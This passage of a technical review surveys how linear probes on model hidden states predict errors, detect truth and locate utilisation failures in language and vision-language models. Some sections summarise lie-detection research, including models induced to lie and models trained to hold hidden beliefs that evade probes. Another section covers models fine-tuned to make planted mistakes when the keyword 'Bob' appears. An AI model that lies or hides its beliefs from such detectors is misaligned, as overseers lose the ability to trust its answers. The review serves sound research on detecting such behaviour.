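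Comparing the probes with the lowest logit is more informative, because the logit needs no training and works on any dataset. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the transferred probes rarely beat the lowest logit. When they did, the training and test datasets mostly required similar skills, as with TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, or the common-sense datasets. Probes also showed some transfer from TriviaQA to maths but not from maths to TriviaQA, which Orgad and colleagues could not explain. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

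The test favoured the probes because it chose the layer using the test dataset's own labels, which you wouldn't have on a new task. The choice of layer can matter a lot. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), which studied scores computed from hidden states without training a probe, found that the best layers were 30 to 31 for maths but 14 to 16 for history and counting. The probes still rarely beat the logit despite this advantage, which makes the negative result more convincing. However, as Li and colleagues point out, the comparison controls for only one visible signal, and it doesn't measure whether a transferred probe would improve a predictor that already uses the logits.

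I also doubt 

that separate mechanisms are needed to explain the failures, because shortcuts particular to each dataset would produce the same pattern. On Winobias, for instance, a model that follows stereotypes will be wrong mainly on sentences that go against them. A probe that detected such sentences would predict errors well there and be useless on maths.

### When wrong answers happen to be longer

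Suppose 80% of the wrong answers in a training set are long, compared with 20% of the right ones. If you pair a random wrong answer with a random right one, the wrong one is long and the right one short in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. Both have the same length in another 32%, and AUROC counts these ties as half. A probe that detected only length would have an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

Held-out questions from the same dataset would give the same score, because long answers are wrong just as often there. Nested cross-validation and shuffled labels wouldn't reveal the problem either. On a new dataset where length has nothing to do with correctness, the AUROC would drop to 0.5. If 30% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right ones were long, it would be 0.30, which is worse than guessing. (Orgad and colleagues' measure would turn this into 0.70.)

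You can add length to the output baseline or regress it out of the hidden states. A shortcut nobody has thought of is harder to deal with, but testing on a new dataset often exposes it.

### Answers that come with the benchmark

*PARALLAX*, by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, compares 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a made-up one, so a method can succeed by detecting differences in how the two are written. A score based only on text similarity had an AUROC of 0.98 on the HaluEval dataset, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

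This text score is an odd control because it uses the reference answer, which no real detector would have, and because the published formula gives both answers in a pair the same value. A rerun on HaluEval provides clearer evidence. A linear probe on the differences between layers had an AUROC of 0.96 with the supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Some of that drop may be because a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than planted ones.

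Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained this probe on each dataset and tested it on the other five. Of the 30 resulting AUROCs, 26 were between 0.45 and 0.61. The highest and lowest were both on HaluBench, 0.725 after training on HaluEval and 0.307 after training on RAGTruth. The average was 0.504, about chance. Scoring each probe by the larger of its AUROC and 1 − AUROC would raise the average to 0.551 without making any probe more useful. Even when tested on the dataset it was trained on, the probe did worse in this experiment than in the main results (0.80 against 0.91 on HaluBench, for example), and the paper doesn't explain why, so these numbers may understate how well the probe transfers.

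*PARALLAX*'s results for RAGTruth need similar caution. The paper's text gives scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method, but its results table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 0.894 on the same benchmark for a linear probe on a model that reads answers written by other models. *PARALLAX* had only about 400 RAGTruth answers for training, so its near-chance results may reflect its set-up more than what hidden states contain.

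### Probes that recognise the dataset

Combining datasets can also create a shortcut. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After they regressed out the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

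Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe detected only the format of the questions. But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so regressing out the benchmark removes nearly all the average differences between the types, whatever caused them. They acknowledge that this may remove genuine signal, and they didn't try regressing out only the option count and length. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the model represents reasoning types, though the original 100% isn't evidence that it does, because the probe could have reached it by recognising the benchmark.

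An error probe could use the same shortcut. Qwen3-14B answered 73.2% of the deductive questions correctly, 93.6% of the inductive ones and 91.2% of the abductive ones. Across all 750 questions, a predictor given only the benchmark each question came from would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.69.

*Grounding Probes* reports a probe that scores 0.894 on all of RAGTruth together, but 0.859 when each task type is scored separately and the scores are averaged. The task types have different error rates, which can inflate the pooled score. Reporting the average within datasets next to the pooled score is an easy way to check for this.

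### The word "not"

Changing the wording of statements can reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut, even if the topic and task stay the same. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two early methods for detecting whether a model represents a statement as true. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on labelled statements, while Burns and colleagues used unlabelled pairs of opposite statements to find a direction in the model's internal representations. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways on LLaMA 30B. For example, the classifier failed on statements containing "not".

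Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs. One difficulty is that other properties, such as being commonly believed, coincide with truth in most training data.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with sets of simple, unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Some sets contained the same statements with "not" inserted. Marks and Tegmark used three LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

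Their data show why negation is difficult. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" remains a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in".

Suppose that a hidden state contains two numbers: t, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a, which is +1 if the city and country are closely associated and −1 if they aren't. Without negation, t and a are always equal, so a probe that classifies a statement as true when t + 2a is positive is always correct. But "Paris is not in France" has t = −1 and a = +1, so it scores +1 and the probe classifies it as true. "Paris is not in Japan" scores −1, so the probe classifies it as false. The probe misclassifies every negated statement, even though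 the hidden state contains t.

### Training on opposites

To address this, Marks and Tegmark trained the probe on statements together with their opposites, which in the example forces it to give t more weight than a. This improved average accuracy on other datasets, but most of the gain from adding negated city statements came on negated statements about Spanish words. Training on statements with "not" helped the probe classify other statements with "not", which is useful but no longer tests it on new wording.

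Number comparisons gave better evidence. For the two larger models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, a very different topic. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tended to be false, so likelihood alone can't explain the success of the truth probes.

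An early abstract of *The Geometry of Truth* claimed that difference-of-means probes generalise better than other kinds. The later version found that they generalise about as well, but that moving hidden states along their directions usually changed the model's output more. Probes that generalised better didn't always have a larger effect on the output. For the 13-billion-parameter model, adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on statements about Spanish words but cut the effect of its direction from 0.71 to 0.26. On this scale, 1 means that the model became as confident that false statements were true as it was for true statements.

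These are concept probes for the truth of supplied statements, not error probes for a model's own answers. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, with their simple statements, they can't tell whether a probe detects truth or common belief. A probe for common belief would miss any error that repeats a popular misconception.

### Matched pairs

To train an error probe, you can sample several answers to each question and use equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each question that has both. The question's topic and difficulty then can't predict the label, and you can match the answers for length too. But you lose every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and those may include the confident errors you most want to catch.

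If most of the false answers in a lie-detection dataset come from one kind of prompt, a probe can score well by detecting the prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same persona prompt. The paper calls for training data in which truth doesn't coincide with other concepts.

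### Mixing datasets and holding some out

Training on several tasks can also help. Adding other tasks to the trivia data improved Kadavath and colleagues' predictions on GSM8K, although they retrained the whole model instead of training a linear probe. To stop a probe from predicting errors by recognizing which dataset a question came from, you can sample the datasets so that they all have the same error rate.

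Researchers can estimate how a probe will do on a new task by leaving out one whole dataset at a time, choosing the layer and penalty using only the others, and testing on the one left out. This gives a more realistic score than a random split of the combined data, where every dataset appears in both the training and test sets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a similar design for lie detection, training a separate probe for each of four models and testing it on types of lie not in the training data.

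The choice of what to hold out can change the conclusion. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors were two probes, a classifier based on token probabilities, and a judge that read the models' reasoning. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four tended to work better on more capable models. But on 13 models with hidden beliefs instilled by training, the probes and the classifier did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Deliberate lies differ from ordinary mistakes, but the result shows that a detector that works on many models can still fail on a new source of false answers.

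### After a model update

A probe trained on one model usually won't work on a separately trained model, because the coordinates of their hidden states don't correspond and may differ in number. *Grounding Probes* predicts for this reason that its probes won't transfer between models, but it didn't test this.

Fine-tuning an existing model is a smaller change, and the old direction may still work afterward. Few studies test this directly, so it is safer to check after each update. Researchers can grade the updated model's answers to a fixed set of questions, retrain a probe on the new hidden states, and compare it with the old probe on held-out questions. If only the retrained probe works, the useful direction has moved. If neither works, the update may have removed the errors that were easiest to detect.

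Retraining the probe for a new model takes little compute, but getting new labels may take a lot of work. *Grounding Probes* estimates that extracting hidden states from a new model takes less than an hour on one A100 GPU, plus a search for the best layer if the architecture is unfamiliar. Its probes judge existing answers by other models, so the old labels remain valid. If an error probe judges a model's own answers, you also have to generate and grade new answers, and set a new threshold if the error rate has changed.

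## Wrong answers from language models that encode the right one

A concept probe can sometimes supply the right answer when a language model gives a wrong one, whereas an error probe can only predict that the answer is wrong. For example, you can train a linear probe to classify statements as true or false from a model's hidden states, then ask the model whether held-out statements are true and compare its answers with the probe's. If the model's answer is wrong and the probe's is right, the error may be a utilisation failure, in which the model encoded the right answer but didn't use it.

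### Four outcomes

On any question, both the probe and the model's answer can be right, or only one of them, or neither. The table gives invented counts for 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the model answers 60 correctly.

| Predictor | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A (70% accurate) | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Probe B (70% accurate) | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
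| Coin toss (50% accurate) | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Probes A and B are both 10 percentage points more accurate than the model, but A gives the right answer for only 10 of the model's 40 errors, while B gives it for 28. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference.

The 28 is also too high as a count of avoidable errors, because the coin toss is right on half of the model's errors without any information. Suppose probe B can decode the answers to 40 of the 100 questions from the hidden states, spread evenly over the model's right and wrong answers, and guesses the rest. B would still be 70% accurate, but of the 28 model errors it got right, it would have decoded only 16 and guessed the other 12.

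You can also predict errors by flagging the answers a probe disagrees with. Probe A flags 10 answers, all of them wrong. Probe B flags 46, of which 28 are wrong and 18 are right. As predictors of error, the flags have an AUROC of 0.625 for A and 0.70 for B. On yes-or-no questions, this AUROC is the average of the probe's accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong and its accuracy on those the model gets right.

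### Why probes and answers disagree

By 2023, researchers had noticed that probes were often slightly more accurate than models' own answers, and some concluded that language models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this interpretation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models from 2019 and 2021. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true or false claims (CREAK). They separated three causes of disagreement:

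- Confabulation: the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is confident in the right one. Liu and colleagues took this word from earlier work and did not mean that the models had any intention to deceive.
- Heterogeneity: the probe and the answer are accurate on different groups of questions.

Only the cases labelled "deception" suggest that a model clearly encoded the right answer but gave a different one. The table lists the accuracy of the model's answers, then the probe's accuracy, then, where Liu and colleagues report it, the accuracy of a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities.

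| Model | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 61.8% / 62.9% / – | 76.1% / 78.8% / 79.7% | 51.1% / 63.5% / – |
| GPT-J | 61.8% / 62.5% / 62.7% | 84.1% / 88.6% / 90.5% | 50.4% / 71.0% / 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely contradicted each other with high confidence. Most disagreements came from confabulation and heterogeneity, which is why averaging their probabilities helped on SciQ.

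"Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the models' answers were barely better than guesses. If GPT-J's answers there were unrelated to the truth, a probe with 71% accuracy would be right and GPT-J wrong on about 35% of the claims. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format and think a better one could change the CREAK results substantially.

The probe also had an advantage over the model because it learned from labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the proportions of the three causes may have changed.

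### Probes that don't need a trained model

The main objection to these comparisons is that a supervised probe may learn the task from its labels and compute the answer itself, even if the model never did.

*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots, includes a test of whether a language model encodes the right answer when it gives a wrong one. The researchers trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B's hidden states to predict whether a recording contained a fault and which of six faults it was. They also asked the model the same questions. For comparison, they trained probes on an untrained copy of the network and on simple statistics of the signals, such as their means and maximums.

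| Predictor | Is there a fault? | Which of six faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Probe on the trained model | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe on signal statistics | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The probe did just as well on an untrained network, so the experiment gives no evidence that Qwen3-4B learned anything useful about faults. The gap between 0.83 and 0.37 therefore isn't evidence of unused knowledge, even though the probe did much better than one trained on shuffled labels (a selectivity of 0.34).

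The model's score is also misleading because the model answered that every recording contained a fault, although only about 38% did. A predictor that always answered "no fault" would have been right every time the model was wrong. The model might still have given "yes" a higher probability for faulty recordings than for the others, so the AUROC of that probability would have been a fairer comparison with the probe.

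*FactoryBench* calls the result for fault presence a read-out failure, meaning that the information was available but the model didn't report it. This is true in the sense that the recordings contained the answer, but the signal statistics are enough to show that, without the model's hidden states. For fault type, *FactoryBench* concludes that the model had learned no representation that a linear probe could detect. The test sets were small, so a modest benefit from training could have gone unnoticed.

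### A narrow set of candidates

A probe can also look better than it is if only a few answers are plausible. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, the 73.9% accuracy on error trials comes from a task whose prompt assigns one word, such as "apple", to a first key and another, such as "banana", to a second. Long stretches of filler separate the assignments from each other and from the question, which asks for the first key's word. The filler also repeats the wrong word 12 times. Another task assigns several words in turn to the same key and asks for the first.

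The researchers trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's final layer with half of 800 trials, then tested it on the trials in the other half where the model chose a wrong word. They put chance at 2% because they scored about 50 candidate words. But their example prompts contain only two or three of these words as values, so a probe that detected which words the prompt assigned and picked one at random would be right much more often than 2% of the time.

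| Task and length of filler | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on errors | Guessing among the assigned words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, 256 tokens | 20.0% | 73.9% | 50% |
| Two keys, 512 tokens | 0.0% | 39.0% | 50% |
| One key, 256 tokens | 6.9% | 35.4% | 33% |
| One key, 512 tokens | 0.0% | 12.4% | 33% |

Of the four results, only the 73.9% clearly beats this guess. Even in that case, the model usually already favored the other word strongly at the start of the question, so a probe could find the right answer by eliminating the model's choice from the words in the prompt. The paper reports no control task that would rule this out.

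The right word may be the second most probable candidate in the model's output, in which case no probe is needed to find it. Checking how often this happens would show whether the probe provides any information beyond the visible output.

Other experiments in the paper give better evidence that these errors are avoidable. Restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 on the two-key task with 1,024 tokens of filler. This shows that the model could answer when the information was nearby, but it doesn't show that the hidden states contained the answer without the reminders. The probe's accuracy fell sharply between 256 and 512 tokens, so the model may have lost the information at longer distances.

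The researchers also copied activations from runs with harmless filler into runs where the model failed. In three models, copying the output of some late attention steps moved the model back towards the right word, while copying the output of some late MLP steps moved it further away. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the best single attention step recovered about 18% of the lost margin between the right word and its competitor. These results suggest that late attention steps contribute to the failure, though no single step accounts for most of it.

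### Models trained to err on a keyword

Researchers can also create the errors themselves, so that they know the model has learned the right answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, when the prompt for an addition problem contains "Bob", the model should accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, so it should accept 25 + 31 = 66 and reject 25 + 31 = 56.

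Mallen and colleagues trained their probes only on Alice prompts, where the right answer and the model's output are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. On Bob prompts, where the two can differ, a probe that detects the right answer should keep working, while one that detects the model's output should start making Bob's mistakes.

They measured how much of the gap between wrong and right answers a probe recovered:

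share recovered = (AUROC_probe − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers sets the floor, and one trained on correct answers to Alice prompts sets the ceiling. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two. It appended each of the two possible answers to the question and gave the probe both resulting hidden states. A simpler logistic regression on the last prompt token recovered 81%.

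In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and tested on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. This test matters in practice because people can most easily label the questions on which the model is least likely to mislead them.

Probes on middle layers usually matched the right answer, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe had at least 95% of its maximum advantage over chance, and they chose it without using any Bob prompts.

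The probe can't have learned to correct Bob's mistakes, because it wasn't trained on them. It might still have learned to compute the answers itself, since the Alice prompts contained the same kinds of question. That seems unlikely for multiplication, where the simpler probe recovered 82% of the gap on numbers of up to three digits. A linear classifier could hardly check such products unless the model had already done most of the calculation. Running the same probes on the models before fine-tuning would help to show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

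The result is good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while its hidden states encode the right one, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Mallen and colleagues trained each model to produce both sets of answers, while many ordinary mistakes happen because the model hasn't learned the right answer. They caution that fine-tuning on a narrow task may have overwritten some of the model's normal processing, and that little else competed with the planted knowledge for space.

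They also built a detector that flagged unusual patterns in the probes' outputs across layers. Without any examples of Bob prompts, it distinguished them from Alice prompts with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Searching the text for "Bob" would have scored 1, and some of Bob's answers are correct, so this score doesn't measure error prediction. But the detector worked less well on datasets where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it responded to more than the name.

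### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary errors and a much wider range of possible answers. They asked three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used a language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

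They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

This measure is the AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as zero. External scores use only the model's token probabilities. The three tested were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read both the question and the answer.

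One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight right-wrong pairs. Ranking by the answer's probability put three pairs in the correct order, ranking by the probability of "True" five, and ranking by the probe's score all eight. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate. A perfect K therefore doesn't mean that the probe can be used to classify a single answer as right or wrong.

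The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four types of fact. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma. The "True" probability was always the best external score, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Asking a model to check an answer can therefore reveal knowledge that its original answer did not.

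Of the studies here, Gekhman and colleagues' best answers the objection that the probe computes the answer itself. They trained the probe on about 2,000 separate questions and made sure these did not reveal the test facts. A linear classifier can't learn who married one person from examples about other people, so the knowledge must come from the model. The large set of candidates also makes it harder for the probe to succeed by elimination. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples and the external scores were not, so part of the 40% may come from that training. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the three external scores.

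For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples. The share falls to 7.2% if we count only questions where no other wording of the correct answer appeared either and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these cases could be luck, especially where the model produced few distinct wrong answers. Random scores would rank the added answer first one time in six with five wrong candidates, and one time in 51 with 50. The added answer also came from a database, while the others came from the model, so the probe may have responded to how the added answer was written. Researchers could test both explanations by adding wrong names from the same database and counting how often the probe ranks one of them first.

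When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% for the model's usual answer to 23.7%. Choosing the most common answer gave 22.0%, and a perfect selector would have reached 44.3%. When they added the correct answer to sets of samples that lacked it, choosing with the probe gave 32.0%.

That last figure depends on showing the model an answer it had not generated. The probe tests whether the model can recognise a correct answer, not whether the hidden states contained that answer while the model was trying to produce one. The knowledge may be stored in the model's weights but become decodable only once the answer appears in the input. To show that an error was a utilisation failure in the narrower sense, a probe would have to identify the right answer from the hidden state at the end of the question, before any candidate appears.

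## Failures between a vision encoder and a language model

When a language model gets a fact wrong, it can be hard to tell whether its hidden states contained the right answer before anyone suggested it. Errors about images are easier to trace because the information needed is in the image and must pass through the vision encoder. Researchers can probe for that information in the encoder, after the projector and throughout the language model, then compare the results with the model's answer.

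*Vision language models are blind* (2024), an early demonstration of the problem, used tasks that people solve almost instantly, such as naming the circled letter in a word or counting overlapping circles. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* that even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did poorly. Newer models have since replaced those two, but a wrong answer still doesn't show where in the model the failure occurred.

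### Probing one concept at every stage

To run such a study, you need a visual property with a known right answer, such as whether there is a pedestrian in the road. You ask the model about it and record its hidden states at several places. You train the same kind of concept probe at each place, with the same labels and the same training and test images. The table shows how to interpret the results on questions the model answers wrongly.

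| Encoder output | After the projector | Last token before the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not decodable | Not decodable | Not decodable | Representation failure: the encoder missed the property or stored it in a form the probe can't use |
| Decodable | Not decodable | Not decodable | Representation failure: the projector lost or transformed it |
| Decodable | Decodable | Not decodable | Utilisation failure: the language model didn't bring it to the position where it answers |
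| Decodable | Decodable | Decodable | Utilisation failure: the output ignores it |

These labels follow Veikherman and colleagues, who classify errors by whether the language model's visual tokens contain the information needed for the right answer. If they do, the error is a utilisation failure.

Real results don't always match a row of the table, because a property can become easier to decode further along the model.

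### Where small driving models lose a concept

Theodoridis and colleagues used a driving simulator to make sets of images that were identical except for one property. This property was whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel was present, how many there were, which of a truck's blinkers was on, which side of the road a pedestrian was on, or which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing. They varied the distance from 5 to 50 metres. Because the scenery was the same within each set, a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the surroundings, the way a "horse" probe might succeed by detecting grass.

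They tested five open-weight models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two versions. They trained the probes on some simulated towns and tested them on another, with 50 test images per class at each distance. To compare yes-or-no questions with counting, they corrected accuracy for chance:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, 95% accuracy on a yes-or-no question becomes 90%.

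The researchers had to condense the encoder's patch vectors before fitting a probe, and they first did this by averaging them all. A probe on this average could hardly detect which blinker was on. In the middle of the language model, however, corrected probe accuracy at short distances rose from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two layers.

This information must have come from the encoder. When the researchers averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, the corrected accuracy at 5 metres was about 85% in Ovis2.5's encoder and 73% in Qwen3-VL's. Both encoders had preserved the light's position, but averaging over the whole image had erased it, so anyone using only that average would have wrongly attributed the failure to the encoder.

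Other information did seem to be lost before the language model. Probes for the presence of a pedestrian or barrel were close to perfect at 5 to 20 metres but did worse at 30 to 50, and this gap arose inside the encoder. At 30 metres, a pedestrian took up only 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. The language model closed part of this gap, perhaps because the question specified what to look for. The projector was a strong bottleneck for orientation in InternVL3.5 but not in the other models.

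Orientation also became harder to decode after the projector. At 5 and 10 metres, probes that kept left and right apart could decode it from Ovis2.5's encoder, but probes on the language model's averaged visual tokens and last token had low accuracy. Theodoridis and colleagues call an error a "perceptual failure" if the information can't be linearly decoded from the model's last layer, and a "cognitive failure" if it can. By their definition, losing orientation inside the language model is a perceptual failure. Veikherman and colleagues would call it a utilisation failure if the visual tokens still contained the orientation, so you can't compare the share of each failure type across studies without checking the definitions.

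Theodoridis and colleagues also checked whether their probes had found directions the models use. Adding a probe's direction to the hidden states could remove a pedestrian from a model's description of a scene or add a second one, while leaving the rest of the description accurate. This didn't work for orientation. The probes for the presence and number of pedestrians worked well on real photographs in most cases, so they had not merely learned quirks of the simulator.

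### Reading points off a chart

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, looked for the same kind of loss in simple scatter plots. Their 768 plots had 1 to 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and colour, on axes from 0 to 8. They asked three open-weight models to count the points, give their coordinates, and calculate distances, extremes and averages. LLaMA-3.2 11B answered 55% of the questions correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 7B 56% and InternVL3 14B 69%. All three always counted correctly when a plot had one point and never when it had 16.

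They then trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of a particular object, such as the red square, and tested them on combinations of coordinates that were not in the training data. In all three vision encoders, test accuracy was 100%. Results in the language models varied:

| Model | Probe accuracy in the language model | Coordinates the model lists itself |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 | Rises gradually but stays below the encoder's | 91% correct on the simplest plots, falling to 20% |
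| LLaVA-OneVision | Drops sharply and doesn't recover | 60% correct at best, falling to 20% |
| InternVL3 | Stays fairly high | Nearly all correct, even with many points |

The model that kept positions most decodable also listed them best, which fits the researchers' conclusion that the handoff from vision to language is the main bottleneck. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and linear probe accuracy may fall only because the language model stores positions in a different form.

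The perfect probe scores show that the encoders preserved the shapes' positions, which rules out loss in the encoder as an explanation for the errors. The scores aren't evidence that the encoders had learned anything about charts, because the axes never changed and a coloured shape's coordinates followed directly from its place in the image. A probe on an untrained encoder might also do well, as one did with the robot recordings in *FactoryBench*.

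Giving the models the correct coordinates in words made LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision much more accurate on most of the basic tasks. But it made all three models worse on questions about the overall pattern of 16 to 128 points, such as whether two variables were strongly correlated, so poor extraction of individual points can't fully explain the errors on those questions.

Tartaglini and colleagues also swapped encoder vectors between pairs of plots. In the earliest layer, swapping only the patches that contained the points always changed the answer as expected. In later layers this worked less often, because information about the points had spread to other patches. A probe restricted to an object's own patches can therefore miss information that the encoder has moved elsewhere.

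### A probe based on word rankings

Veikherman and colleagues asked what share of errors are utilisation failures. They used 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset in which people outlined objects and described their attributes. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose one object's colour, material or shape from a list of 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

Their probe uses the language model's own output step, which normally converts the final hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. They apply this step to the visual tokens at every layer, a technique called the logit lens. If a token comes from a patch of a yellow car, "yellow" will often rank above other colours. The token's evidence score for yellow is

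score = (competing colour words ranked below "yellow") / (all competing colour words)

The score is 0.9 if "yellow" outranks 36 of 40 competing words, including variants such as capitalised forms. Veikherman and colleagues average this score over the visual tokens inside the object's outline to get one number per layer, then fit a logistic regression to predict from those numbers whether the object has the attribute. The table gives AUROCs for colour, material and shape.

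| Method | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-based probe | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.94 / 0.87 |
| Ordinary linear probes | 0.93 / 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.94 / 0.86 |
| Highest probability of the attribute word | 0.79 / 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.82 / 0.67 |

Ordinary linear probes did almost as well on Qwen. The main advantage of the rankings is that one probe can cover a whole category, including a colour missing from its training data, while ordinary probes need labelled examples of every colour. Shape was the hardest attribute for both models, probably because a single patch can show an object's colour but not its outline.

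To answer correctly, a model must also find the right object, so Veikherman and colleagues added a second probe for that. The best version measured whether the object's name in the question attended more to image patches inside the object's outline than to those outside it. Together, the two probes had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. These figures measure how well the probes detect attributes that are present, not how well they predict the models' errors.

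### How many errors are utilisation failures

The combined probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. If the probe were perfect, these would be the shares of utilisation failures. But a probe can miss evidence that is there or respond to something else, so Veikherman and colleagues derived bounds on the true share, μ.

They altered each image in two ways that were meant to leave the right answer unchanged. One weakened the evidence by adding noise to the object, and the other strengthened it by blurring everything else. The bounds are

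1 − N / N_weak ≤ μ ≤ E / E_strong

where all four quantities are shares of the original errors. N is the share in which the probe finds no evidence, N_weak is that share after the evidence has been weakened, E is the share in which it finds evidence, and E_strong is that share after the evidence has been strengthened.

Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20% of errors, and blurring the object raises this to 60%. The lower bound is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67. If the probe finds evidence in 90% of the errors after the object is highlighted, the upper bound is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. So between 67% and 89% of the errors would be utilisation failures.

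The lower bound comes from splitting the errors without detected evidence into two groups. In some, the model encoded the evidence and the probe missed it. In the others, the evidence was absent. The second group alone can't be larger than N, so

N ≥ (1 − μ) × (share of truly missing evidence that the probe reports as missing)

The last factor is unknown. Veikherman and colleagues assume that it is at least N_weak, so the probe identifies missing evidence at least as reliably when the evidence is truly missing as when they have added noise. Substituting N_weak and rearranging gives the lower bound. The upper bound needs a matching assumption, that the probe detects truly present evidence at least as often as it detects evidence after highlighting.

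With 30% noise, the lower bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Highlighting barely changed the probe's results, so the upper bound provides little information.

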